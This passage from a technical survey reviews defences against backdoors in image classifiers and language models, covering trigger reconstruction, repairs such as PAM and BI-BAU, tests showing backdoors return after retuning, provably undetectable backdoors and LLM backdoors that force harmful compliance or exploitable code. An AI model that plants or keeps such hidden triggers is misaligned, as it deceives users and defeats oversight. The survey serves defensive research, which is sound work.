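They also argue that BadNets is hard to find because its features are not prominent. With the penalty, a BadNets network still classified clean images well from the features outside the mask, with a loss of 0.26. On a WaNet network the loss was 2.34, which they take as a sign of strong backdoor features. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a ten-class network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of about 2.30. The WaNet mask also still covered 90% of the features, and the remaining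 10% may have contained too little information to classify anything. Only Bpp's loss, at 2.80, was clearly above 2.30.

*REFINE* (2025) reports a different result for BadNets. In its test, BTI-DBF reconstructed the BadNets patch well, but its reconstruction of a Blend trigger looked very unlike the real one.

Xu, Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, BAN, which perturbs neurons to push a backdoored network towards the target class, as Adversarial Neuron Pruning does. The results of this "neuron noise" varied between runs, so BAN also passes only the features outside the mask to the final layer. It then checks whether the wrong predictions are concentrated in one class. BAN assumes that the backdoor's neurons are sensitive to noise, so it relies less on those neurons standing out in the features.

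BAN's repair uses neither the mask nor a reconstructed trigger. It fine-tunes all the weights $w$ and biases $b$ with

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ L\big(f(x;w,b),y\big)+\lambda\,L\big(f(x;(1+\delta)\odot w,\,(1+\xi)\odot b),y\big),$$

where $\delta$ and $\xi$ are the noise and $\lambda=0.5$. The network must classify clean images correctly with and without the noise. The table shows the ASR on CIFAR-10 after each repair.

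| Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 99.79% | 13.12% | 1.97% |
| Blend | 100% | 99.99% | 39.28% | 100% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.03% | 4.89% | 0.91% |
| Input-aware | 97.88% | 0.46% | 0% | 1.59% | 1.48% |
| Bpp | 99.93% | 4.46% | 98.13% | 2.73% | 2.58% |

BTI-DBF removed most of the BadNets backdoor even though it had failed to flag most BadNets networks as backdoored. It was weakest against Blend, which is consistent with the results in *REFINE*. FeatureRE had no effect on BadNets, the simplest trigger.

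Plain fine-tuning removed the WaNet, input-aware and Bpp backdoors, so these attacks are a poor test of whether reconstruction helps, even though they motivated the move to feature space. Reconstruction also substantially reduced accuracy on Tiny ImageNet. Against WaNet, BTI-DBF lowered accuracy from 58.32% to 39.49%, while BAN lowered it to 50.69% and fine-tuning to 51.53%. All three brought the ASR below 2%.

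### MARTINI: generating whole triggered images

*Mitigating Backdoor Attacks via Trigger Reconstruction and Model Hardening* (2026) introduces MARTINI, which alters images in the feature space of a separate network rather than that of the suspect network. Its generator follows a design from *DECK* (Tao, Liu and colleagues, 2022) that targets triggers covering the whole image. MARTINI is also meant to handle small patches.

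The generator works in four steps. It

1. shifts and rescales the image's colours to a learned average and spread;
2. passes the image through a ready-made encoder, which turns it into features;
3. divides the feature map into a grid and applies a separate small convolution to each region;
4. uses a decoder to turn the altered features back into an image.

The encoder and decoder stay fixed, and the search adjusts only the colour settings and the convolutions. Training the decoder takes about 33 minutes, but one decoder works for different suspect networks and datasets.

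Convolutions suit these triggers because the change to each pixel depends on that pixel and its neighbours. In a simplified 2 × 2 region with values $x_0$ to $x_3$, a convolution with weights $u_0$ to $u_3$ changes the first pixel by

$$\delta_0=(u_0-1)x_0+u_1x_1+u_2x_2+u_3x_3.$$

If $u_1=1$ and the other weights are 0, the pixel takes its neighbour's value, as in the one-pixel warp. If $u_0=0.5$ and the others are 0, the pixel becomes half as bright. The same weights therefore change different images in different ways. Separate convolutions for each region can represent filters that, for example, turn the centre orange and lighten the edges. MARTINI assumes that a trigger follows local rules, which may vary across the image but are the same for every image.

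To find the weights, the search minimises

$$L_{\text{CE}}(f(\hat x),y_t)+\alpha\big(\lambda_0L_{\text{content}}+\lambda_1L_{\text{SSIM}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{smooth}}+L_{\text{norm}}\big).$$

The first term pushes the generated image $\hat x$ towards a target class $y_t$. The other four keep it similar to the original in its encoder features and visible structure, prevent abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, and keep its colours close to those of ordinary images. The search adjusts $\alpha$ as it runs, much as Neural Cleanse adjusts its mask penalty. In a test on CIFAR-10, the full method left an ASR of 1.41%, but leaving out any one of the four other terms raised this to between 32% and 43%.

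MARTINI then retrains the suspect network on the generated images with their correct labels. DECK, which describes its training more fully, mixes generated images with clean ones and keeps generating new ones as the weights change. Each round concentrates on the pair of classes that the training seems likely to push furthest apart, so the defender doesn't need to identify the attacker's target first.

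The tests cover 14 attacks. Nine are familiar types: BadNets, Blend, Adaptive-Blend, SIG, WaNet, LIRA, the input-aware attack, a clean-label patch and a hidden text string. The others are patches that vary in look and position, Instagram filters, a generative network that restyles images (DFST), and two clean-label attacks with optimised triggers, Narcissus and COMBAT. On average, MARTINI reduced the ASR from 96.56% to 5.17%, while the best of 12 other defences reduced it to 26.56%.

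Those 12 include fine-tuning, Fine-Pruning, Neural Attention Distillation, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, Reconstructive Neuron Pruning, I-BAU, FT-SAM and Feature Shift Tuning. They do not include FeatureRE, BTI-DBF, BAN or AWM, so MARTINI's large lead doesn't show that it beats its closest competitors.

MARTINI's results on filter triggers are easier to interpret because another organisation had trained the networks. MARTINI removed the backdoors from all 34 of them that came from a US government competition, leaving an average ASR of 0.55%. Fine-tuning repaired 17 of the 34, Neural Attention Distillation 21 and Adversarial Neuron Pruning 15. MOTH, an earlier method that reconstructs patches for pairs of classes, repaired 28.

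On a DFST network, the default settings left an ASR of 5.89%, and changing one setting at a time raised it to between 6.67% and 17%. This could suggest that the developers chose the defaults by looking at the ASR, but DECK had already used the same three loss weights four years earlier.

MARTINI also worked against an attacker who ran MARTINI's trigger search during training and trained the network to resist the triggers found. At a 20% poison rate, this attack had an average ASR of only 66.20%, which MARTINI reduced to 10.33%. The attacked network's accuracy was also only about 83%, compared with 91.52% for a clean one, which might make a buyer suspicious. In networks that locate objects in street scenes, MARTINI reduced the average ASR from 97.06% to 5.79%. It was less effective in three text classifiers, where it reduced the ASR from about 92% to 16%.

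### LoRA as Oracle: two repairs for two kinds of trigger

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) returns to pixel masks but uses them only when the reconstruction seems to have worked. The method first guesses the target class by training a low-rank adapter for each class. The adapter is a small correction to one layer's weights, trained to make the network predict that class. It is the product of two thin matrices, so at rank 8 a 512 × 512 layer needs 8,192 new numbers instead of 262,144. If the network already contains a shortcut to the class, the correction should be small and point in much the same direction as the existing weights.

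The method makes this guess twice, once with clean images and once with synthetic ones. If the guesses agree, it selects one class to repair; otherwise, it selects a small group. It then runs Neural Cleanse's search for a mask and pattern. If the mask is compact, the defender freezes the original weights and trains an adapter on correctly labeled images that contain the reconstructed trigger. If the mask is large and diffuse, the defender briefly fine-tunes the model on clean images instead. Arazzi and Nocera report that about 71% of their settings gave a compact trigger that the adapter could remove.

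They assume that a diffuse trigger shares many features with clean images, so clean training will weaken it. This is doubtful as a general rule, because Blend covers the whole image yet survived plain fine-tuning in the BAN paper's tests and in those of Zhu and colleagues.

Arazzi and Nocera tested BadNets, Blend and WaNet on four datasets and four network designs. When the target was guessed correctly, the repair left an average ASR of 19.9% (median 9.7%) and an accuracy of 78.2%. I-BAU left a lower ASR, 8.3%, but also a lower accuracy, 54.6%. One of the worst results was an ASR of 46.1% on CIFAR-100 for BadNets, whose trigger is an ordinary patch.

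The method is fairly safe to use on a network that may have no backdoor. It wrongly started a repair on a quarter of 48 clean networks, and these repairs lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 points.

Narcissus was harder because both guesses at the target class were wrong in three of four CIFAR-10 networks. When that happens, the method repairs each candidate class in turn and keeps the repair that lowers the ASR. On a ResNet-18, this reduced the ASR to 1.6%. But Arazzi and Nocera's threat model assumes that the defender cannot activate the backdoor, and the drop in ASR cannot be measured without the real trigger. A defender could only test with the reconstructed trigger, which had already given misleading results for Neural Cleanse on Trojan Square.

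## PAM and BI-BAU: defences judged by whether the backdoor returns

A low attack success rate (ASR) after a repair means that the trigger no longer works on the repaired network, but much of the backdoor may still be in the weights, and a little further training could restore it. People who download a repaired network often fine-tune it on their own data, which may contain triggers. Min, Qin and colleagues, who had developed Feature Shift Tuning (FST), tested whether backdoors return in this way in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (2024).

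### The retuning test

Min and colleagues repaired backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and then trained each one for five epochs on 1,000 images. Between one and ten of these images carried the attacker's trigger and the target label. The rest were clean, to keep ordinary accuracy from falling.

The table gives results for a ResNet-18 with a 5% poison rate. The first column of figures shows the average ASR after repair, and the other columns show ASRs after retuning. "Hidden string" is Li, Li and colleagues' attack, which hides text in each image.

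| Network | Average before retuning | BadNets | Blend | Hidden string | Clean-label patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 0.7% | 0.2% | 8.1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 1.3% | 1.1% | 4.9% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) | 1.5% | 100% | 54.9% | 82.7% | 97.9% |
| I-BAU | 2.9% | 100% | 100% | 94.0% | 99.3% |
| FT-SAM | 3.0% | 100% | 78.9% | 72.2% | 97.9% |
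| FST | 0.7% | 100% | 99.9% | 85.5% | 90.4% |
| BTI-DBF | 1.5% | 100% | 99.8% | 68.6% | 100% |

After retuning, the attack success rate (ASR) returned to an average of about 82% with ANP and 85% with FST. Before retuning, a defender could not have told from the ASR that these repairs were any worse than one made with the true trigger.

The first two rows are controls. If a network that never had a backdoor also reached 100%, the result would show only that a few triggered images can teach the backdoor to any network. The clean network's ASR did rise substantially with ten BadNets images instead of five, so Min and colleagues chose a different number of triggered images for each attack (one for Blend, two for the clean-label patch, five for BadNets and ten for the hidden string). The test works only in a narrow range, with enough triggered images for a badly repaired network to relearn the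 trigger but too few for a clean network to learn it.

The second control starts from the same backdoored weights as the other repairs. Min and colleagues added the attacker's real trigger to a tenth of the clean set, kept the correct labels, and fine-tuned the network for 20 epochs. Its ASR stayed low after retuning, so a network that once had a backdoor does not always relearn it quickly. But this network had been trained to give correct answers when the trigger was present, and retuning first had to undo that training. On Blend it even did better than the network that was never backdoored. A network may therefore pass the test because it resists the trigger, even if traces of the backdoor remain.

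The backdoor did not always return. On ResNet-50, a larger network, retuning after I-BAU raised the ASR for BadNets to only 17.9%. At a 1% poison rate, the ASR for Blend stayed below 1% after ANP. But most of the repairs failed on most of the attacks, and language models can fail in the same way. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure* (2026), training a repaired model for one epoch on five poisoned examples raised its ASR from 0% to 100%. *Backdoor Mitigation via Invertible Pruning Masks* (2025) reports that researchers have also revived backdoors without changing the weights, including in networks repaired with FT-SAM and Shared Adversarial Unlearning (SAU).

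### The path back to the backdoored network

To explain these results, Min and colleagues looked at the networks that lie between the backdoored one and the repaired one. If $\theta_0$ holds the backdoored weights and $\theta_1$ the repaired weights, each value of $t$ between 0 and 1 gives a mixture

$$\theta_t=(1-t)\,\theta_0+t\,\theta_1 .$$

Along this line, accuracy on clean images hardly changed, while the ASR rose from near zero at the repaired end to near 100% at the backdoored end. For the ordinary repairs, the ASR passed 20% once the backdoored network made up more than about half of the mixture. For the network repaired with the true trigger, it was still at most 2% at that point and stayed low until the backdoored share exceeded 80%.

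Min and colleagues conclude that ordinary repairs end training too early, just after the trigger stops working. At that point, a small change to the weights can restore the backdoor while clean loss stays low. The comparison alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, since only one kind of repair behaved differently and it also had information that the others lacked. Better evidence comes from a method that deliberately moves the weights further from those of the backdoored network.

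### Path-Aware Minimization

Path-Aware Minimization (PAM) trains the network on clean images and on images with triggers reconstructed by BTI-DBF, all correctly labelled. Before each update, it steps from the current weights $\theta$ back towards the backdoored weights $\theta_0$:

$$\tilde\theta=\theta+\rho\,\frac{\theta_0-\theta}{\|\theta_0-\theta\|_2}.$$

It then computes the gradient of the loss at $\tilde\theta$ and applies it to $\theta$:

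$$\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta\,\nabla L(\tilde\theta),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\rho$ the length of the step back. (Training starts at $\theta=\theta_0$, where the first formula divides zero by zero, so the first update needs separate treatment.) FT-SAM also shifts the weights first, but in the direction that raises the clean loss.

Suppose a single weight controls the backdoor. It starts at 1, and the trigger works whenever the weight is above 0.4. Ordinary training lowers the weight to 0.4 and stops, because the loss on triggered images is then zero. With $\rho=0.3$, PAM computes the loss at 0.7 when the weight is 0.4. The trigger still works at 0.7, so PAM keeps lowering the weight until it reaches 0.1. Retuning now has to raise the weight by 0.3 before the trigger works again.

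On the ResNet-18 with a 5% poison rate, PAM reduced the average ASR to 2.24%, and retuning raised it only to 4.55%. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. After retuning, the average ASR was 0.95% on CIFAR-100 and 7.48% on Tiny ImageNet, where the hidden-string attack reached 14.26%.

The reconstructed triggers cannot explain this result, because BTI-DBF uses the same kind of images and the backdoors still came back. Min and colleagues also combined BTI-DBF's images with sharpness-aware minimisation, the technique behind FT-SAM. After retuning, that combination had an ASR of at least 92% for all four attacks. The direction of the weight shift, towards the backdoored network, therefore seems to matter.

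Min and colleagues chose $\rho$ separately for each attack on CIFAR-10 (0.5 for Blend and the hidden string, 0.9 for the other two), which a real defender could not do. For Blend, at least, the exact value mattered little as long as it was large. The ASR after retuning was 33.29% with $\rho=0.1$, 2.69% with 0.5 and 0.30% with 0.9, while accuracy fell by two points over that range. They recommend raising $\rho$ until clean accuracy falls to the lowest level the defender will accept.

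### BI-BAU: repair as deliberate forgetting

PAM gets its triggers from BTI-DBF, so it may fail on backdoors that BTI-DBF reconstructs badly. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) do not use BTI-DBF's triggers in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*. (They are not the Zhu and Wei who developed FT-SAM.) Their method, Blind Inversion-Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning (BI-BAU), generates adversarial examples during the repair, as SAU does, but adds terms meant to make the network forget the backdoor.

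Catastrophic forgetting is the tendency of a neural network to lose an old skill when it learns a new one. It is usually unwanted, but Zhu and colleagues want to cause it selectively, so they describe the network's history as three tasks learned in sequence: ordinary classification, the backdoor, and the repair. They call the repair complete if the final network gives the same outputs as a clean network on both clean and triggered images, which is a stricter standard than a low ASR.

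To find out what such a repair requires, they treat the network as linear in its weights. If training moves the weights by $\Delta\theta$, the output for an image $x$ changes by

$$\nabla_\theta f(x)\cdot\Delta\theta .$$

Suppose a network has two weights, and the output's gradient is $(1,0)$ for a clean image and $(1,1)$ for a triggered one. Learning the backdoor moves the weights by $(0,3)$, which raises the triggered output by 3 and doesn't change the clean output. A repair that moves the weights by $(0,-3)$ cancels the backdoor without changing the clean output. A repair of $(-3,0)$ also cancels it, but lowers the clean output by 3.

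The repair should therefore push directly against the change that created the backdoor, and at right angles to the direction the clean task depends on. A defender knows neither direction, so Zhu and colleagues turn the requirement into two conditions on the adversarial examples used for training:

1. The backdoored network assigns the altered image to the attacker's target class.
2. A clean network would still give it the correct label.

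A genuine triggered image meets both conditions. The defender can check the first by running the backdoored network, but has no clean network for checking the second.

### The alternating steps

This leaves two unknowns, the altered images and the clean network, and each would be easier to find if the other were known. BI-BAU uses expectation-maximisation, a statistical method that alternates between two such unknowns. Its current guess at the clean network is the network under repair. The first step holds this network fixed and searches for images that meet the conditions. The second step holds the images fixed and trains the network on them. As the network gets cleaner, it should provide a more accurate test of the second condition.

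Let $f_b$ be the original backdoored network, $f_\theta$ the network under repair, $x$ a clean image with label $y$, $\tilde x$ its altered version and $y_t$ the target class. The image search maximises

$$-L\big(f_b(\tilde x),y_t\big)-\lambda_1L_{\text{kd}}+\lambda_2L_{\text{prior}} .$$

The first term makes the backdoored network predict the target class. When the target is unknown, BI-BAU instead pushes the network's prediction away from the correct label. $L_{\text{kd}}$ is small when $f_\theta$ classifies $\tilde x$ correctly, with probabilities similar to those $f_b$ gave the unaltered image, so this term serves as a proxy for the second condition.

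$L_{\text{prior}}$ steers the change in the image's features. If $z(x)$ holds the features entering the final layer, and $w_b$ and $w$ are that layer's weights in the backdoored and current networks, then

$$L_{\text{prior}}=\big\langle z(\tilde x)-z(x),\,w_b-w\big\rangle-\cos\!\Big(\beta+\frac{k\pi}{2}\Big).$$

The inner product is large when the features move in the direction that separates the backdoored final layer from the current one. The angle between the change in features and the clean features is $\beta$. With $k=1$, the cosine term favours a change at 90° to the clean features, which harms them least. Lowering $k$ to 0.2 moves the preferred angle to 162°, almost directly opposite the clean features. This removes more of a backdoor that overlaps with clean features, but lowers accuracy more.

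The search takes 20 gradient steps and may change each colour value by at most 25 on the 0–255 scale. The second step then adjusts the weights to minimise the ordinary loss on clean images plus

$$L\big(f_\theta(\tilde x),y\big)+\frac{\gamma_1}{1+d^\top F_u\,d}+\gamma_2\,d^\top F_c\,d,\qquad d=\theta_b-\theta .$$

Here $\theta_b$ holds the original backdoored weights, so $d$ is the distance each weight has moved. The Fisher information matrices $F_c$ and $F_u$ estimate how strongly the network's predictions depend on each weight, for clean and adversarial images respectively. The last term comes from elastic weight consolidation, an existing method for preventing forgetting, and penalises changes to weights that matter for clean images. The middle term encourages changes to weights that matter for adversarial images, since it shrinks as those weights move away from their backdoored values.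 It would shrink just as much if they moved in a direction that strengthened the backdoor, so the first term, which trains the network to predict correct labels, has to determine the direction.

Zhu and colleagues tested the additions on four attacks. Plain adversarial training left an average ASR of 5.3%, but retuning raised it to 65.7%. With only $L_{\text{prior}}$ and the middle term of the second step added, ASR after retuning was 6.8% and clean accuracy was 80.8%. With the full method, they were 5.5% and 84.2%. These two terms, which target the backdoor, therefore account for nearly all of the reduction in ASR that lasts through retuning, and the other two recover accuracy.

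### Results, including backdoors that overlap with clean features

The main comparison used a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, usually with a 10% poison rate, and a clean set of 5% of the training data. Five of the ten attacks mix the backdoor's features with those of ordinary images: SIG, Narcissus, Refool (whose trigger is a reflection like one in a window), and two adaptive attacks that leave some triggered training images correctly labelled. The table shows the ASR after retuning and uses the version of BI-BAU that is not given the target class.

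| Attack | True trigger | PAM | ANP | BTI-DBF | SAU | BI-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.0% | 58.1% | 3.6% | 88.6% | 96.9% | 3.6% |
| Blend | 0.0% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 96.5% | 45.2% | 4.3% |
| WaNet | 0.1% | 19.4% | 6.9% | 97.7% | 96.1% | 12.8% |
| Input-aware | 0.8% | 9.6% | 51.6% | 29.1% | 68.5% | 7.0% |
| Hidden string | 26.1% | 1.9% | 44.9% | 2.3% | 73.5% | 7.0% |
| Refool | 70.8% | 82.5% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 88.5% | 11.6% |
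| SIG | 0.0% | 69.6% | 71.2% | 92.9% | 88.1% | 33.8% |
| Narcissus | 2.6% | 72.7% | 99.3% | 95.4% | 93.8% | 20.9% |
| Adaptive-Blend | 0.0% | 72.5% | 62.6% | 61.2% | 72.9% | 4.9% |
| Adaptive-Patch | 0.0% | 45.6% | 70.9% | 31.0% | 53.9% | 19.0% |
| Average | 10.0% | 45.2% | 51.4% | 68.3% | 77.7% | 12.5% |
| Average before retuning | 0.4% | 12.9% | 17.1% | 25.5% | 10.8% | 3.9% |
| Clean accuracy before retuning | 87.4% | 83.1% | 86.3% | 85.9% | 84.4% | 84.2% |

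BI-BAU has by far the lowest average of the five defences that do without the true trigger, and its lead is largest where the features overlap. Some of the other high figures are not returns at all, because the repair had failed from the start. Before retuning, ANP left an ASR of 97.5% for Narcissus, and BTI-DBF left 83.3% for SIG. For Narcissus, BTI-DBF had seemed to succeed, with an ASR of 1.4%, before retuning raised it to 95.4%. (The paper's text gives 80.88% for BTI-DBF's initial result, but that is Neural Cleanse's figure in its table.)

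Clean accuracy fell by about six points, from 90.3% without a defence to 84.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, BI-BAU lowered accuracy from 47.8% to 36.3%, and retuning raised its average ASR to 31.9%, compared with 64.6% for PAM and 4.2% for the true trigger. The SIG backdoor returned almost completely, with an ASR of 96.7%. When BI-BAU was given the target class, its average ASR after retuning was 13.5% and its accuracy was 33.7%. On a vision transformer, a different kind of image network, the version without the target class failed against BadNets, the simplest attack, whose ASR returned to 55.0%.

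Zhu and colleagues also designed attacks against their own method, in which the attacker trains the network to give triggered images nearly the same features as genuine target-class images. BI-BAU kept the ASR below 9% after retuning, but accuracy fell from about 92% to 75%, a drop few defenders would accept.

One reason to be careful with BI-BAU's lead is that Zhu and colleagues set $k$, the learning rate and one of the penalties according to the attack type. They used $k=0.8$ for most attacks, 0.4 for Refool and 0.2 for SIG, Narcissus and the adaptive attacks. These are the attacks on which BI-BAU gains most, and a defender would not know to change the settings.

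Zhu and colleagues' results also disagree with Min and colleagues'. In Min and colleagues' test with the same network design and poison rate, the BadNets backdoor returned to 1.5% after PAM and 100% after ANP. Zhu and colleagues found almost the opposite, 58.1% and 3.6%. The two teams' networks and settings differed in several ways. Zhu and colleagues also report retuning with 0.02% of the training set, or ten clean images, while Min and colleagues used close to 1,000. The 0.02% may be a mistake for 2%, but if it is correct, Zhu and colleagues' test was much harsher.

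The true-trigger control failed on Refool. Even a network repaired with the real trigger returned to an ASR of 70.8% after retuning, so a high ASR after retuning is a poor measure of repair quality for this attack. BI-BAU's ASR was 11.6%, far below that of the control, which was meant to represent an ideal repair. One explanation is that adversarial training makes a network slower to learn any new faint pattern. If so, BI-BAU's success would come partly from resisting retuning rather than from removing the backdoor.

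A second measurement gives some support to that reading. Zhu and colleagues compared the activity of backdoor-related neurons in the repaired and original networks, on a scale where a clean network scores about 0.12 and the backdoored one about 0.88. BI-BAU's scores were low, which they take as evidence that the backdoor is gone from the inner layers. But SAU's scores were nearly as low and the backdoors still came back, so the score does not predict whether a backdoor will return. For the hidden string, SAU scored 0.04 and the backdoor returned to 73.5%, while BI-BAU scored 0.19 and the backdoor returned to only 7.0%.

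### How far the linear theory holds

Zhu and colleagues call their condition on the repair necessary, but their proof does not establish this. The proof requires the repair to cancel the backdoor's effect on the outputs for triggered images, then concludes that the repair must reverse the whole change in the weights. Reversing the change is the only solution in the example with two weights, but a real network has millions of weights and many other solutions. The condition is therefore sufficient but not necessary.

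The linear formula is accurate for extremely wide networks whose gradients stay almost constant during training. Ordinary networks change their internal features as they learn, and a backdoor is often such a change. The proof also assumes that the clean and backdoor tasks are orthogonal. This assumption fails for the attacks that BI-BAU handles better than other defences. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this overlap between the tasks and use $k$ to adjust for it.

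The theory also assumes that a network learns the clean task before the backdoor, although in practice it learns the backdoor within the first few epochs. Zhu and colleagues trained a BadNets network in both orders and got similar accuracy and ASR. This is reasonable support for using the assumption, but they tested only one attack.

The two conditions on adversarial examples are also weaker than they appear. An ordinary adversarial example meets both if it fools the backdoored network but not a clean one, even if it is unrelated to the trigger. The theory is best read as motivation for the loss terms, and the evidence for those terms comes from the experiment that removed them.

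### Removing a backdoor that no one can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that an attacker can add a backdoor to any model so that no efficient test can detect it by querying the model. For one family of training methods, based on random features, the backdoor stays undetectable even to a defender who has the weights and the training data. An efficient search that reliably found triggers in backdoored models but not in clean ones would detect the backdoor, so trigger reconstruction cannot work against such backdoors.

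It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. They call a repair secure if the repaired model is accurate and essentially the same whether or not the original had a backdoor. They prove that a defender can meet this standard, which is much stricter than the retuning test, when the correct answers follow certain simple rules.

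Suppose the correct answer is close to a linear function of the input, and the attacker has corrupted the model's answers for one input and everything near it. The defender draws a random line through that input and queries the model at two distant points on the line. If the model outputs 7 at a distance of 2 and 13 at a distance of 4, the answer at distance 0 should be 1, regardless of the model's output there. The defender repeats this with other lines and takes the median of the results. An attacker cannot corrupt most of the distant points without making the model visibly inaccurate, so the backdoor remains in the model but no longer affects the answers.

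Goldwasser and colleagues extend this to polynomials. For a class of yes-or-no functions that includes shallow decision trees, they build a new model. They query the suspect model only to learn which terms matter, then estimate the size of each term from clean data, so nothing the attacker chose carries over.

These results do not yet apply to image classifiers, because the proofs assume that inputs are spread evenly over a known range and that the correct answers follow one of these simple rules, which the labels of photographs do not. Extrapolation also magnifies errors. For an input of 3,072 numbers, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the basic linear result would require the model's usual error to be about 61,000 times smaller than the error the defender will accept.

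The undetectable backdoors also need an attacker who controls the weights or the randomness used in training. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can act only through the labels of poisoned data cannot make a trigger rule that is cryptographically hard to reconstruct. If training can learn the rule from the attacker's examples, a defender with as many labelled examples, including triggered inputs, can learn it the same way. In the repair problem, however, the defender has only clean inputs.

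## Repairing language and vision-language models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. A defender reconstructing a trigger can change a pixel's brightness slightly, but can't change a token by a small amount because no token lies partway between "cat" and "dog". The model looks up each token in a table to get its embedding, a list of numbers that the later layers work on. Gradients reach the embedding but cannot pass back through the table to show which token to try next. Trying every trigger is also impractical. BERT, a widely used language model, has 30,522 tokens and therefore about 28 trillion possible three-token triggers.

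A model's range of possible outputs can also make triggers harder to reconstruct. A defender can still search a text classifier label by label, as in Neural Cleanse, because it chooses from a few labels, but a model that writes text has no such list to search. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) gives examples of backdoors that make a model comply with any harmful request, steer the sentiment of its answers, or write code that an attacker can exploit.

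### DBS: searching with a mixture of tokens

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, get around the lookup table by letting each position in the trigger hold a weighted mixture of all the tokens. Their method is known as DBS. If $e(c_j)$ is the embedding of token $c_j$, position $i$ of the trigger receives

$$e_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,e(c_j),\qquad \alpha_{ij}=\frac{\exp(w_{ij}/\lambda)}{\sum_k \exp(w_{ik}/\lambda)}.$$

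The shares $\alpha_{ij}$ are positive and add up to 1. For each possible target label, gradient descent adjusts $w_{ij}$ until the mixture makes the model give that label to clean texts.

However, an attacker could not type a mixture of thousands of tokens. The model was trained only on real tokens, so its response to mixtures is largely arbitrary, and the search finds successful mixtures even in clean models. The temperature $\lambda$ controls how mixed the result is. If three tokens have $w$ values of 2, 1 and 0, their shares at $\lambda=2$ are 51%, 31% and 19%. At $\lambda=0.25$, the first token has 98%, so the mixture is almost a real token.

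If the search starts at a low temperature, it quickly settles on a token that has little effect and cannot leave it. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature and checks the loss at regular intervals. If the loss is below a set bound, DBS halves the temperature. If not, it multiplies the temperature by five, up to a maximum of 2, and adds random noise to the $w$ values. DBS backtracks in this way because the real trigger gives a very small loss at any temperature, so a result with a large loss cannot be the real trigger.

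Shen and colleagues tested DBS on models from the US government's TrojAI competition that classify the sentiment of a text, label names in it, or answer questions about it. DBS distinguished backdoored models from clean ones with 90.5% to 97.5% accuracy. Each scan took three to ten minutes.

To repair a model, they use the reconstructed trigger $\hat t$ and its target label $\hat y$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\big)-L\big(f_\theta(x_i\oplus\hat t),\hat y\big)\Big],$$

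where $x_i\oplus\hat t$ is the text with the trigger inserted. In 20 backdoored models for each task, the average ASR fell from 98.0% to 5.1% for sentiment, from 95.7% to 3.2% for names and from 99.8% to 9.1% for questions. Accuracy fell by less than two points. The main results include no control trained on clean text alone, so it is unclear how much of the repair came from the trigger.

An attacker can make DBS less reliable by keeping the backdoor's training loss from becoming very small. In the strongest version of this attack, detection accuracy fell to between 55% and 65%, but the backdoor then worked only about half the time.

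The reconstructed trigger words may not have to match the attacker's exactly. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also set off harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. But this may depend on the model. In *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, 20 varied phrases activated the backdoor 60.4% of the time in a model with 0.5 billion parameters. In models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, the same phrases worked only 5.4% and 12.9% of the time, although the exact trigger always worked. An approximate trigger might therefore be enough to repair the small model but not the larger ones.

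### Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning

DBS's repair penalises the attacker's label on triggered text but doesn't reward the correct one. Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi (2026), in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal*, argue that this kind of unlearning can redirect a trigger instead of disabling it. Raising the loss for the attacker's label lowers that label's score and raises every other score $z_k$. Since $\partial L/\partial z_k$ equals the label's probability $p_k$, the most likely of the other labels gets the largest increase, whether or not it is correct. If there are only two labels and the attacker's is "positive", the repair also pushes positive reviews that contain the trigger towards "negative". The ASR doesn't measure this error, because it counts only texts that move to the attacker's label.

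Their method, TICU, trains the model to give the same answer with and without the trigger. For a clean text $x$ and the same text with a trigger, $x^t$, it minimises

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+D\big(f_\theta(x),f_\theta(x^t)\big)+0.1\big[1-\cos(h(x),h(x^t))\big]+0.05\,\|\theta-\theta_b\|_2^2 .$$

$D$ measures how far apart the two sets of predicted probabilities are, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence in both directions. The third term compares the model's internal features $h$ for the two texts, and the last keeps the weights close to the backdoored weights $\theta_b$.

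TICU draws its triggers from a distribution rather than searching for a single one. To estimate that distribution, Chapagain and colleagues cluster the training data, select a small, tight group of suspicious examples, and collect the words, phrases or sentence structure that these examples share. Because this requires the poisoned training data, TICU is of little use to a defender who has only downloaded a model.

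TICU was tested on five models, three datasets and three attacks. Each repaired model's accuracy on triggered text was compared with that of a model retrained from scratch on clean data. TICU came closer to the retrained model's accuracy than the best alternative did in 30 of the 45 combinations. When the trigger was a rare sentence structure in the news topics dataset, the Mistral model repaired with TICU was only 46.8% accurate on triggered text, compared with 78.5% for the retrained model, although the best alternative did no better.

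The term that keeps the weights near their backdoored values mattered most. Without it, one Qwen model gave 40.9% of triggered texts the attacker's label, up from 9.3%. This is surprising, since Path-Aware Minimization achieves a lasting repair by moving the weights away from their backdoored values. Chapagain and colleagues think the term stabilises the unlearning, but they did not test whether the backdoor returns after further training.

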